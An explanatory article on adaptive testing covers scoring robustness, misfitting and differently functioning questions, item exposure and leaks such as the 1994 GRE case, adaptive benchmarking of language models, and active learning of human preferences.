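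### Giving surprising answers less weight

Other scoring methods keep the response model but give less weight to answers that don't fit it. Jian and colleagues give the example of a fixed test of ten questions whose difficulties run from −4 to 4. A candidate who gets the five easiest right and the rest wrong has an estimated ability of 0.06. Under the two-parameter model, missing one of those five lowers the estimate to −0.76, whether the missed question has a difficulty of 0 or of −4.

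The biweight method, which Mislevy and Bock proposed in 1982, gives an answer less weight the further the question's difficulty is from the candidate's estimated ability, and no weight if the gap is more than four units. It estimates an ability of −0.73 for the candidate who missed the question of difficulty 0. For the candidate who missed the very easy question, the estimate is 0.05, almost what it would have been without the slip.

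The same example shows a drawback of allowing for guesses and lapses on every question. With a 20% guess rate and a 5% lapse rate, the estimate for the candidate with no surprising answers drops from 0.06 to −0.13. The estimate for one who missed only the question at −2 drops from −0.76 to −1.82, because the model now gives less credit for some right answers that could have been guesses.

Gao, Zhao and Wang (2026, *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses*) have since developed a method for adaptive exams that gives more weight to answers on questions that match the candidate's ability. In their simulations, it improved ability estimates both for candidates with aberrant answers (slips, guesses or cheating) and for those who answered normally. An analysis of real data also supported it.

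Methods like these depend on the ability estimate recovering at least partly after a mistake. The mistake loses weight as the estimate moves away from the difficulty of the missed question, but if the estimate stays near that difficulty, the mistake looks like an ordinary wrong answer and keeps its weight. These methods should therefore be more helpful to a candidate with two slips than to one who is careless throughout.

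### Questions that don't fit

The exam's model of its questions can also be wrong. *The (non)impact of misfitting items in computerized adaptive testing* (DeMars, 2022) simulated exams in which 0%, 10% or 30% of the questions a candidate received did not follow the assumed curve. DeMars made these questions fit poorly near the ability level where each should have been most informative, which is where an adaptive exam would use it.

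The damage was still small. When 30% of the questions misfit, the ability estimates tended to be somewhat more biased. The reported standard error was too low only in that condition, and only for higher-ability candidates. *CAT and Item Misfit*, a systematic review and simulation presented in April 2026, also found stable ability estimates and accurate classifications when questions misfit. Removing the worst questions hardly reduced the error. The study attributes this resilience to well-calibrated question banks and criticises testers for using fit statistics unsuited to adaptive exams.

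Averaging explains much of this. If nine of 30 well-matched Rasch questions differ by half a unit from the difficulties the program uses, and each is equally likely to be harder or easier, the resulting error is typically about 0.05 units. If all nine are harder, it is about 0.15. Both are well below the standard error of 0.37 that such a test has anyway. A longer test with the same share of bad questions would reduce the first error but not the second.

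DeMars and *CAT and Item Misfit* both study misfit in individual questions. Their results are good evidence that a few badly modelled questions won't ruin an exam. They are much less reassuring about candidates who run out of time, have seen leaked questions, or belong to a group for whom many questions are harder, because the errors in those cases can all be in the same direction.

### Running out of time

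The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school, once chose each question adaptively under strict time limits. Bridgeman and Cline (2004), in *Effects of Differentially Time-Consuming Tests on Computer-Adaptive Test Scores*, analysed the results of more than 100,000 people and concluded that about half would have had to guess on the last six questions of the analytical section to finish in time.

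Stronger candidates had to guess even more, because the program gave them harder questions, which usually took longer. Candidates who happened to get especially time-consuming questions also appeared to score lower than others of comparable ability. Bridgeman and Cline caution that this comparison is complicated, because time-consuming questions are often difficult and the section measured more than one skill.

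The three-parameter model used for the GRE allows for guessing, but not for a candidate who stops reading the questions. As a rough example, suppose a section has 35 questions with a discrimination of 1 and a 20% guess rate. If someone answers 29 normally and guesses blindly on the last six, their estimated ability falls by about 0.37 units on average, nearly as much as the test's standard error of 0.41. Adding a 2% lapse rate to the model would barely help, because these mistakes fall on questions near the candidate's estimated ability, where allowing for lapses reduces each mistake's effect on the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.48.

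### Reliability on paper and in practice

Testers often justify adaptive exams by their reliability, a figure between 0 and 1 that is higher when random error affects the scores less. For an adaptive exam, they have to calculate this figure from the response model, so the same model produces both the scores and the estimate of their reliability. Benton (2021), in *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception*, checked such figures against real exam results.

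Benton took 159 school exams, mostly English GCSEs and A Levels, each with at least 5,000 candidates, and imitated an adaptive exam by selecting about half of each candidate's existing answers. The test of each method was how well the shortened exam's scores correlated with the same students' performance in all their other exams. Benton then converted reliability and predictive value into an equivalent test length, using the Spearman–Brown formula. If a full exam has reliability ρ, a random selection that makes up a fraction k of it has

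$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The full exams had an average reliability of 0.878 and the adaptive halves 0.853, which by this formula is what a random 81% of the questions would give. Judged by predictive value, the adaptive halves were worth only 69%:

| Half-length exam | Equivalent length by reliability | Equivalent length by predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, discrimination estimated | 81% | 69% |
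| Best fixed selection, discrimination estimated | 71% | 66% |
| Adaptive, Rasch-type model | 65% | 62% |
| Best fixed selection, Rasch-type model | 59% | 60% |
| Random selection | 51% | 50% |

When the model estimated discrimination, adaptive selection seemed to beat the best fixed selection by ten percentage points, but by only three when judged by predictive value. This mismatch largely disappeared when Benton repeated the analysis with simulated answers that followed the model, so the real answers' poor fit to the model must have caused it. Yet the standard fit statistics had shown no obvious problem. One possible explanation is that choosing the most informative questions subtly changes what the exam measures, for example by favouring some topics over others.

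The adaptive halves still predicted other results slightly better than the fixed ones, with an average correlation of 0.785 against 0.782, though Benton doubts that many people would care about differences of this size. A real adaptive exam could also choose from a much larger bank than the few dozen questions available here. The results are evidence that the gain from adaptive exams is smaller than advertised, but they do not show that adaptive exams are worse.

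The large samples also avoided another source of overconfidence. When testers estimate the properties of questions from a few hundred people, some questions look more discriminating than they are, and an adaptive program tends to pick those. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* points out that ignoring errors in these estimates makes the reported standard errors too small. An exam that stops at a set level of precision may then stop too early.

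### Questions that are harder for some groups

A question can also be harder for some people than for others of equal ability. A maths problem about cricket, for example, may be easier for candidates who know the rules. Testers call this differential item functioning. Kaptur, Kern and colleagues (2024) argue that the traditional methods for detecting it work poorly in adaptive exams. If an exam assigns such a question the same difficulty for everyone, it will misjudge the affected group and choose less suitable questions for them.

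The issue also arises when the candidates are language models, as in the adaptive medical exam in *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) examined whether questions keep their difficulty for language models after translation. They gave 103 models 400 questions in each of seven languages, taken from a translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and estimated each question's difficulty separately for each language.

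Some languages are harder for the models overall, which does not by itself make a question behave differently. To remove this effect, Dhar and colleagues put the languages on a common scale using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least. They then tested the remaining questions for shifts relative to English:

| Language | Tested questions with a significant shift | Average size of the shift, in units of ability |
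|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21% | 1.05 |
| French | 22% | 1.12 |
| German | 25% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 27% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69% | 2.67 |

These shifts are large. If a model would get a question right half the time in English, a shift of 1.05 units changes that chance to 26% or 74%, depending on the direction, and a shift of 2.67 units changes it to 6% or 94%. In a set of translated maths word problems, 34% to 63% of the tested questions shifted, depending on the language. An adaptive exam that used English difficulties for Swahili questions would often ask questions far from the model's level and then score the answers using the wrong difficulties. Shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel, but a short exam has few questions to average over.

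Discrimination transferred even less well than difficulty. For the maths problems, the average rank correlation between pairs of languages was about 0.5 for difficulty and 0.1 for discrimination. This matters for choosing questions because a question's expected information grows with the square of its discrimination. Dhar and colleagues used the difficulties and other properties of MMLU questions in one language to select the most informative half. They checked how well scores on the same questions in another language reproduced the ranking of language models on the full test. For language models left out of the fitting, the median correlation was 0.88 when the questions were selected with the Rasch model, 0.78 with the two-parameter model and 0.73 with the three-parameter model.

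The richer models still fitted the answers better within most languages, so a better fit in one language did not lead to a better choice of questions for another. Dhar and colleagues chose a fixed set of questions for each language rather than running an adaptive exam. They also tested only language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and different questions may be hard for larger ones.

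## What happens when an adaptive test keeps choosing the same questions?

A program that always picks the most informative question uses only a small part of its question bank. Later candidates can learn those questions from earlier candidates, and a question is much easier for someone who already knows it than the response model predicts.

### Why a few questions do most of the work

Under the two-parameter model, information grows with the square of discrimination, so a question with a discrimination of 2 can provide up to 1 unit of information, while one with a discrimination of 1 can provide only 0.25. The first question still provides more than 0.25 units about anyone whose ability is within 1.3 points of its difficulty. If abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a question of average difficulty with a discrimination of 2 is a better choice for about 80% of candidates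 than any question with a discrimination of 1, even one that matches their ability exactly.

Many programs also start everyone at the same ability estimate. Every candidate then gets the same first question, followed by one of two second questions, depending on the answer. Across all tests, the first five questions can come from at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 questions, however large the bank. Su, Choe and Chang (2025), in *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing*, simulated the effect with a 120-question personality questionnaire. Across 100 sessions with people of the same ability, the usual method used only 8 different questions for a five-question test and 25 for a twenty-question test.

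Testers describe this concentration with two figures. The exposure rate of a question, e, is the share of candidates who see it. Test overlap is the share of one candidate's questions that another candidate also gets, averaged over pairs. With many candidates it is approximately

$$\text{overlap}\approx\frac{\sum_i e_i^2}{\sum_i e_i}$$

Suppose each candidate answers four questions from a bank of twelve. The program could use all twelve equally often, or give two of them to everyone and spread the other two places evenly over the remaining ten:

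| | Even use | Concentrated use |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rates | 33% for all twelve | 100% for two, 20% for ten |
| Average exposure | 33% | 33% |
| Test overlap | 33% | 60% |

Overlap can reveal concentration, which average exposure cannot do because it always equals the test length divided by the size of the bank. Overlap also shows how many of the questions a candidate could learn from a friend who remembers the whole test, which here is 60% instead of 33%.

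### The GRE in 1994

In 1994 Kaplan Educational Centers, a test-preparation company, sent staff to take the computerised GRE and remember what they could. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) offered the exam almost every day without changing all the questions. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) that 20 employees each took the test once and, by Kaplan's count, collected 70% to 80% of its questions. Kaplan showed the results to ETS but not to students. ETS suspended the computerised exam for the last week of December to reduce the share of candidates who saw any one question, and planned to resume on 3 January.

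Accounts differ on the numbers. The Deseret News wrote that "about 20" people recreated "portions of the test". Viadero (1998), in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, gives 22 test-takers. In *ETS and Test Cheating*, FairTest, a group critical of standardised exams, cites court documents that mention portions of 200 questions.

ETS sued Kaplan, partly for breach of copyright, and argued that the adaptive format prevented people from memorising questions and passing them on. The two sides settled in January 1998. Kaplan paid $150,000 and promised not to copy ETS questions again, but did not admit breaking the law. According to Viadero, the judge said Kaplan had proved that some questions came up often enough to make cheating possible, a fault that ETS had since corrected. ETS had found no evidence that anyone had cheated this way, and its president,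 Nancy Cole, pointed out that coaching companies had a commercial interest in seeing computerised tests fail.

Two ETS test developers had warned of the danger a year before the launch, according to FairTest. ETS nevertheless used one pool of questions from November 1993 to September 1994 and a second for the next three months. Cole later testified that one or two people with good memories could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage, and was also concerned about how much the tests taken by Kaplan's staff overlapped.

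Spreading the questions evenly would not have been enough. If each test used a random 10% of the pool, twenty people with perfect memories would together see 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% of it. So a program also needs fresh questions or several pools. Zhang and Chang (2005) worked out when several pools protect better than one large pool if the program picks questions at random (*The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*).

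### How a leaked question misleads the program

Suppose a candidate of ability −1 is given a question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. Under the model, this candidate has a 1.8% chance of answering correctly. If the candidate has memorised the answer and recalls it 90% of the time, the question is as easy for them as one with a difficulty of −2.1. Translation can shift a question's difficulty for language models by similar amounts, but leaking a question always makes it easier.

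After the right answer, the program raises its estimate of the candidate's ability and picks harder questions. If the candidate can't answer those, the mistakes bring the estimate back down. If the candidate has memorised many of them too, the estimate stays too high.

The balance is easy to calculate in a simple case. Assume that every question matches the current estimate and has a discrimination of 1, that nobody guesses, and that the candidate gets 90% of leaked questions right. If s is the share of leaked questions in the test, the estimate settles d units above the true ability, where the candidate gets half the questions right:

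$$0.9\,s+(1-s)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}=0.5$$

| Share of leaked questions in the test | Overestimate of ability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 2.20 |
| 56% or more | No limit until the leaked questions run out |

The reported standard error shrinks as usual in all four cases. The share s can also grow during the test. Strong candidates tend to see the same few hard questions, which are the most likely to leak, and a weak candidate whose estimate has risen far enough gets more of these questions.

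This helps explain why studies disagree about whether adaptive exams are especially vulnerable. Kara, Doğan and Erdem-Kara (2024), in *Robustness of Computer Adaptive Tests to the Presence of Item Preknowledge*, cite a 2009 study in which adaptive exams withstood small-scale cheating better than conventional ones. But Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006), in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, found that organised theft could do very severe damage, especially if the thieves took the test soon after a new pool came into use.

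Kara and colleagues simulated 1,000 candidates who each answered 30 questions from a bank of 300. They treated the most exposed questions as leaked and gave some below-average candidates a 90% chance of answering those correctly. In the worst case, 20% of all candidates had this knowledge and 30% of questions had leaked. Under the two-parameter model with maximum-likelihood scoring, this raised the root-mean-square error from 0.30 to 0.53.

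That average includes the honest majority. If their errors stayed the same, the cheaters' typical error must have been about 1.0, and the reported average bias implies that they gained about 0.9 units each. The three-parameter model was less accurate than the two-parameter model without cheating but more accurate when leaks were widespread, at least when a prior stabilized the scores, because it treats correct answers to leaked questions like lucky guesses and gives them less weight. Its error rose from 0.33 to 0.44, while the two-parameter model's rose from 0.28 to 0.48.

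### Limiting how often a question appears

The simplest control is to choose at random among the best few questions, often five. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* notes that this keeps similar candidates from always getting the same question, but may not keep every question's exposure below a chosen limit.

The Sympson–Hetter method, from 1985, sets such a limit by separating the selection of a question from its use. Before the exam goes live, testers do the following:

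1. Choose a maximum exposure rate r, such as 20%, and give every question j a pass probability k_j of 1.
2. Simulate several thousand tests and count how often the program selects each question.
3. If the program selects question j in a share S_j of tests and S_j is above r, set k_j to r/S_j. Otherwise set it to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no exposure rate is noticeably above r. One round is not enough, because holding back one question makes the program select others more often.

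During the real exam, the program selects the best question and draws a random number between 0 and 1. It asks the question if the number is below the question's pass probability, k_j, and otherwise moves on to the next best. A question that the program would select in 80% of tests gets a pass probability of 0.25, which reduces its exposure to 20%.

These probabilities come from simulated candidates who follow the response model. If real candidates have different abilities or answer differently, the real exposure rates can exceed the limit. The limit also applies only to the overall exposure rate. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* (Kelly, 1999) describes a simulation in which a very hard question had an exposure rate of 20% overall but nearly 100% among the most able candidates. Yi and colleagues compared three methods and found that choosing the most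 informative question with Sympson–Hetter control was the most vulnerable to organised theft.

Stocking and Lewis (1995), in *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, proposed a method that Kelly describes in its conditional form. Each question has a separate pass probability for each of several ability levels, which testers find by simulating candidates at that level. During the exam, the program does the following:

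1. It ranks the available questions by how useful they are at the current ability estimate, and looks up their pass probabilities k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on for that level.
2. It calculates the chance that each question is the first to pass. This is k₁ for the best question, (1 − k₁)k₂ for the second, (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)k₃ for the third, and so on.
3. It draws one random number to pick a question according to these chances.
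4. It asks that question and excludes the better-ranked ones it passed over for the rest of the test.

ETS was using this method for the GRE by 1999, according to Kelly.

Conditional control needs a large bank, because a 30-question test with a 20% limit must draw on at least 150 questions at every ability level. The cost in precision depends on how good the extra questions are. As a rough example, take 150 questions that all match a candidate's ability, with discriminations spread evenly from 0.5 to 2:

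| Exposure limit at this ability level | Questions in use | Information from a 30-question test | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25.7 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 75 | 20.2 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 150 | 13.1 | 0.28 |

With the 20% limit, the test would need about 59 questions to be as precise as the unrestricted one. A bank with twice as many questions of each quality would bring the standard error back to 0.22.

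Stratification by discrimination, which Chang and Ying proposed in 1999, follows from their advice to save the most discriminating questions for late in the test:

1. Before the exam, testers sort the bank by discrimination and divide it into, say, four groups of equal size.
2. They divide the test into four stages of equal length.
3. In the first stage, the program uses only the least discriminating group and picks the question whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate.
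4. It moves to the next group at each stage and reaches the most discriminating questions last.

The method uses all groups equally but doesn't limit the exposure of any single question. It reduced accuracy only slightly in simulations reported in *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations*. The typical error was 0.210 with stratification and 0.204 when the program always picked the most informative question. Stratification raised the average standard error from 0.196 to 0.203, which about 7% more questions would offset. However, these exams varied in length, so stratification may also have made them longer.

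The international PISA school assessment has a design that also becomes more selective as the test goes on. According to *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA*, the program gives each unused question the weight

$$w_i=(1-s)\,R_i+s\,I_i$$

and asks the one with the highest weight. I is the question's information, R is a random number between zero and the highest information on offer, and s is the share of the test already completed. The first question is therefore random, and information dominates towards the end.

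Su and colleagues make every choice partly random. The probability of choosing a question falls exponentially with the uncertainty it would leave. For a bell-shaped posterior, a question that would leave a 10% smaller standard deviation is only about 11% more likely to be chosen, so the choice is often close to random. In simulated ten-question tests from a bank of 50, this method used the whole bank and had the same average error, 0.95, as the usual method of always picking the most informative question. The simulated answers came from a richer model than the one used for scoring. An error that large makes it hard to tell methods apart, but the result also suggests that the usual method gained little here.

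### Adaptive benchmarks of language models

Language model benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, often thousands, and running them all is expensive. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models and then always asked a new language model the most informative question. The study tracked six language models during training. On MMLU, with a fiftieth of the questions, its rankings predicted performance on a related benchmark better than rankings from random questions did, and scores fluctuated less from one checkpoint to the next.

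*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to six safety benchmarks. Wherever the method could reproduce the full ranking with a correlation above 0.90, it used at least 80% fewer questions. On AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 prompts that test whether a model responds safely, it used 99.9% fewer, or about six prompts per model. In some of the benchmarks, a few questions provide most of the information that distinguishes one model from another.

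*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, an adaptive test that uses the three-parameter model and data from more than 3,000 language models. ATLAS picks each question at random from the five most informative and stops when the standard error reaches a set target, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500. Its average test length ranged from 30 to 89 questions across five benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with 5,600 usable questions, 41 questions chosen by ATLAS gave an average error of 0.157 units of ability, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions.

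The target standard error in that run was 0.1, which would normally mean an average error of about 0.08. On HellaSwag, much of the gap disappears when Li and colleagues use the same scoring method for the short test and the full bank. On two other benchmarks, the average error remains about 0.14. Some of these tests may have reached the 500-question limit before meeting the target, but the gap could also mean that the tests are less precise than stated.

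Li and colleagues report an average exposure of about 4% to 11% and a test overlap of 11% to 24%, and interpret these as broad use of the bank because a fixed set would score 100% on both. But if ATLAS used all 5,600 HellaSwag questions equally, both figures would be 0.7% for a 41-question test. The reported overlap is about 15 times that. The reported average exposure, 3.9%, is also higher, which makes sense only if it leaves out questions that no model received. In that case, ATLAS used about 1,060 of the questions across 386 models. ATLAS chooses randomly only from the second question onward. The first is always the one with a difficulty closest to zero, so its exposure rate is 100%.

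Li and colleagues also suggest that low exposure reduces the risk of contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. That may be true of a secret question bank, but the five main benchmarks here are public, so their questions can end up in training data however rarely ATLAS uses them. Li and colleagues have also published their calibrated question banks, so a developer seeking a better score could work out which questions matter most and train a model on those.

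The ATLAS paper does not test for contamination, although it notes that memorisation may be one reason weak models get some hard questions right. Calibrating ATLAS on models released before May 2024 and testing it on later ones raised its average error on ARC, a science benchmark, from 0.084 to 0.126. Leaked questions could contribute to this rise, but so could other differences between older and newer models.

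The best measurements of contamination come from complete benchmarks. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' answers to original and reworded questions. A model that has memorised the original should do worse on the new wording. For 47 public models on four benchmarks, the rankings from the two versions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect cheating. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, two models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test fell 10 and 17 places on the reworded questions.

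Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination among these models is mostly uniform, so it raises scores without changing the order. An adaptive test would also partly correct for uniform contamination, because questions that most of the calibration models had memorised would already be rated as easy. The danger comes from a model that has memorised more than the others, particularly if that includes the questions the program chooses most often. In the twelve-question example, a model that has memorised the two most exposed questions has memorised half of every adaptive test, but on average only a sixth of a test with random questions.

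## What goes wrong when a machine chooses its questions about what a person values?

Questions about a person's values don't come with known correct answers. The person's choices are the main evidence, so a program that interprets them using a wrong model of how the person chooses may have nothing to check its conclusions against.

The usual method is active reward learning, which Biyik and colleagues use to learn how people want a robot or a car to move. The program repeatedly picks the most informative pair of options, asks which one the person prefers, and updates its estimate of the weights w the person puts on a list of features. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the person chooses option A over option B depends only on w·ψ, where ψ is the difference between their features.

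### One answer, worked by hand

Suppose a program lists two features of a ride in a self-driving car, speed and the gap to the car in front. It considers three types of passenger equally likely. It shows the passenger two rides. Ride A is one unit faster, and ride B leaves a gap one unit larger, so the difference in features, A minus B, is ψ = (1, −1). The passenger picks B.

| Type of passenger | Weights (speed, gap) | Chance of picking A | Prior | Posterior after B |
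|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | (2, 0) | 88% | 33% | 8% |
| Balanced | (1, 1) | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Cautious | (0, 2) | 12% | 33% | 59% |

Bayes' rule gives the last column. Before the answer, the program predicted an even chance of A or B, which is one bit of uncertainty. Given the type, the average uncertainty was 0.68 bits, so the question's expected information gain was 0.32 bits.

Now suppose ride A is one unit faster and also leaves a gap one unit larger. All three types would pick A 88% of the time, so the expected gain is zero and the program won't ask the passenger to choose between A and B. Even if the passenger picked B, the posterior would not change, because each type had the same 12% chance of picking B.

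Expected information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights alike. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that this can waste questions on weights that affect few situations. It also ignores where the reward will be used, so a robot that learns in a simulator and then works in a home may ask about differences that hardly matter in the home. Their method instead favours questions after which the remaining candidate rewards imply the same behaviour in the target setting. It learned rewards that transferred to new settings up to 85% better, but it still assumes that some choice of weights predicts the person's answers well.

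### How the assumptions can fail

Suppose a passenger's reward is speed minus twice the harshness of braking, but the designer has listed only speed as a feature. If the faster ride in every pair the program asks about also brakes harder by the same amount, each extra unit of speed lowers the reward by one. The program learns a weight of −1 for speed and predicts every answer correctly. On an empty motorway, where faster rides brake no harder, it then predicts a 27% chance that the passenger will choose a ride that is one unit faster, when the true chance is 73%. Random pairs from motorway driving would have given the weight the right sign. An adaptive program selects pairs for informative differences in the listed features and does not control what else changes with them.

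The model can also be wrong about noise. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a wrong noise level does not change which option a program ranks highest if it uses maximum-likelihood weights. The likelihood depends only on the ratio of the weights to the noise, so the error rescales all the weights equally. But the error does change how certain the program is. Suppose a person must be either the hurried or the cautious type, with even odds. With the correct noise level, one choice of B raises the probability of the cautious type to 88%. A program that assumes half as much noise would raise it to 98%. If its rule is to stop at 95%, it would end the test after that one answer, which is misleading 12% of the time.

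People also differ. Biyik and colleagues asked ten people 150 questions each about driving, and another 150 about a robot that tosses an object towards two baskets. Most wanted similar driving, but one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another dismissed some collisions as near misses. Three preferred the nearer basket and the rest the farther one. The researchers learned separate weights for each person, but if a program pooled equal numbers of people with weights of +2 and −2 for the farther basket, the best-fitting shared weight would be zero. More answers would increase the program's confidence in that zero, which wrongly implies that nobody cares which basket the robot aims for.

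Some people form their preferences while answering. The usual posterior treats the weights as fixed throughout, so the order of the answers doesn't affect it. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological evidence that choices in unfamiliar situations are often unstable at first. It also describes a study by Boestler and colleagues in which people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in ten daily sessions of 60 comparisons. Many participants' weights varied considerably from session to session.

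Adaptive selection could add to this instability. Suppose a program asks someone several questions in a row about the years of life a transplant would add, because its estimate of how much they value those years is uncertain. If the questions lead the person to see life years as the central issue, their later answers will partly reflect the program's influence. Random questions can influence people too, but not in a way that depends on their earlier answers.

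Finally, people get tired or leave. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), 22 people who did not finish the questionnaire had answered 8.3 questions on average. The standard deviation was 11.2, which suggests that many left almost at once and a few much later, but these figures don't show whether tiredness was the reason. The difficulty of the questions also matters. In a user study of robot movements, *CRED* (2026) limited each task to six questions, and participants reported less mental effort when its method generated the questions than when two other methods did.

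### Simulated choices about kidneys

Keswani and colleagues tested several of these failures by comparing adaptive question selection with random selection. Kidney allocation motivated the study, but they simulated the people and their choices. Each simulated person compared cases with 3 to 15 features, usually by a weighted sum with random weights, and answered 5 to 50 questions. The researchers fitted a linear model to the answers and checked its predictions on 1,000 new comparisons. They repeated each test with 50 simulated people.

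They tried two adaptive methods. The version-space method fits a boundary between the two kinds of answer and asks about the comparison closest to it. The Bayesian method picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain. As long as preferences were stable, linear and free of noise, both methods beat random questions. The table shows how the Bayesian method fared otherwise:

| Simulated person | Accuracy compared with random questions |
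|---|---|
| Keeps only the most important of 5 features after 10 answers | Higher within about 10 more answers |
| Keeps only the most important of 10 features after 20 or 30 answers | Similar or lower |
| Switches to unrelated weights, 5 features | Higher within about 20 more answers |
| Switches to unrelated weights, 10 features | Similar or lower |
| Uses a decision tree, few features | Similar or lower |
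| Uses a decision tree, many features | Slightly higher after 30 answers |
| Uses a few interactions between features | Higher after 30 answers |
| Uses many features missing from the model | Little difference |
| Adds random error to each comparison | Higher, even with a lot of noise |
| Has weights that vary from question to question | Similar at almost every noise level |

A decision tree applies if–then rules. It might favour patients over 50 regardless of their exact age, a rule that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. Features interact when the weight of one depends on the value of another, as when a patient's dependants count for more if the patient is young. With only a few interactions, the linear model is nearly right, and the version-space method also beat random questions.

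A change of preference hurts adaptive selection because the old answers remain in the data, as they do with random questions, and also influence which questions come next. In simulations with ten features, too few questions remained after a late change for the adaptive methods to recover their lead. The changes came at a preset time regardless of the questions asked, so the simulations do not cover preferences that the questions themselves create.

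The two kinds of noise had different effects, and the likely reason is visible in the formulas. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, d the number of features, σ the noise level and ‖ψ‖ the overall size of the difference between two patients. If a random error enters after the person has scored both patients, the chance of choosing A is

$$P(A)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\psi}{\sigma}\right)$$

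If the weights themselves vary around an average w*, it is

$$P(A)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d\;w^*\!\cdot\psi}{\sigma\,\|\psi\|}\right)$$

Doubling all the differences between the patients makes the first kind of answer more reliable. It doesn't affect the second, because w*·ψ and ‖ψ‖ both double. A program can therefore reduce only the first kind of noise by choosing patients who differ more. The first formula is close to the Bradley–Terry model, so the response model is nearly right in that case. The version-space method asks about the closest comparisons, where this noise does the most harm, and its advantage disappeared as the noise grew.

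In most of these failures, adaptive questions lost their advantage over random ones but did not do much worse. The effect was more severe in Sloman and colleagues' simulations of gamblers, where a wrong model made adaptive questions systematically worse. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving early answers less weight or allowing for interactions in the model, but these changes require some idea of what is likely to go wrong.

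### Robots and assistive devices in 2026

People who teach a robot by demonstration may focus on some features and neglect others. Someone showing it how to carry a mug might keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. If the robot takes its prior from those demonstrations, that prior is wrong about the neglected feature, and the robot wastes questions correcting it.

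Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, remove that belief before the questions begin. Their method sorts the features into three groups and builds a prior from them:

1. For features that the person taught well, it keeps what the demonstrations revealed.
2. For neglected features, it discards the learned weights and starts from a flat prior.
3. For features that seem irrelevant to the task, it puts the weights close to zero.

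Almost all the uncertainty now lies in the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions by expected information gain asks about those. In simulations with two tasks, the method improved the reward of the chosen movements by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with standard active learning. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. When the method wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and did worse until new answers replaced that information.

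The robot can also tell the person which features to concentrate on. This makes the answers easier to interpret, but they contain no information about how the person would balance those features against the rest. In the simulations, the standard method eventually performed worse with these explanations than without them. One participant in the user study was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

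Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, study assistive devices, such as exoskeletons, for which each question is expensive. The user has to try a new setting for about two minutes before comparing it with the last one. The program therefore learns two things at once, how each setting affects the user and which effects the user likes. Park and Collins simulated 30 users and counted the questions until the program mispredicted only 10% of choices:

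| How the program chose settings | Questions needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly | 958 | 32 hours |
| By expected information gain | 563 | 19 hours |
| By their new method | 413 | 14 hours |

The new method picks the setting whose trial should most reduce uncertainty about the other settings for which the user's preference is still unclear. These times are long because many of the test's comparisons were close. On moderately difficult or easier comparisons, the method reached 10% error after about 50 questions.

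A linear reward model never got below 10% error, while a flexible one (a Gaussian process, which can learn curved relationships) kept improving. The simulated users' rewards were curved, so no linear model could match them. Both models were tested with the same method of choosing questions, so the comparison shows the error caused by the wrong model, not the extra harm from choosing questions adaptively. Leaving out features that mattered to the users sharply increased the error, while adding irrelevant ones increased it only modestly.

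Some adaptive methods can perform poorly even with a flexible model. Choosing questions by expected information gain helped when users cared about few outcomes, but with the largest number of outcomes tested, it needed more questions than random selection. This happened even though the simulated rewards were of the kind the flexible model assumes. Park and Collins suggest that the method favors regions with little data, where the remaining candidate rewards disagree because each extrapolates differently.

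### Tests with real people

Few studies have compared adaptive and non-adaptive questions on real people's preferences. Biyik and colleagues had no random baseline in their study of ten people. Park and Collins have not yet tested their method on people. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) includes a user study and notes that its simulated users follow fixed rules, while real people are flexible, have prior beliefs and explore more or less depending on their confidence.

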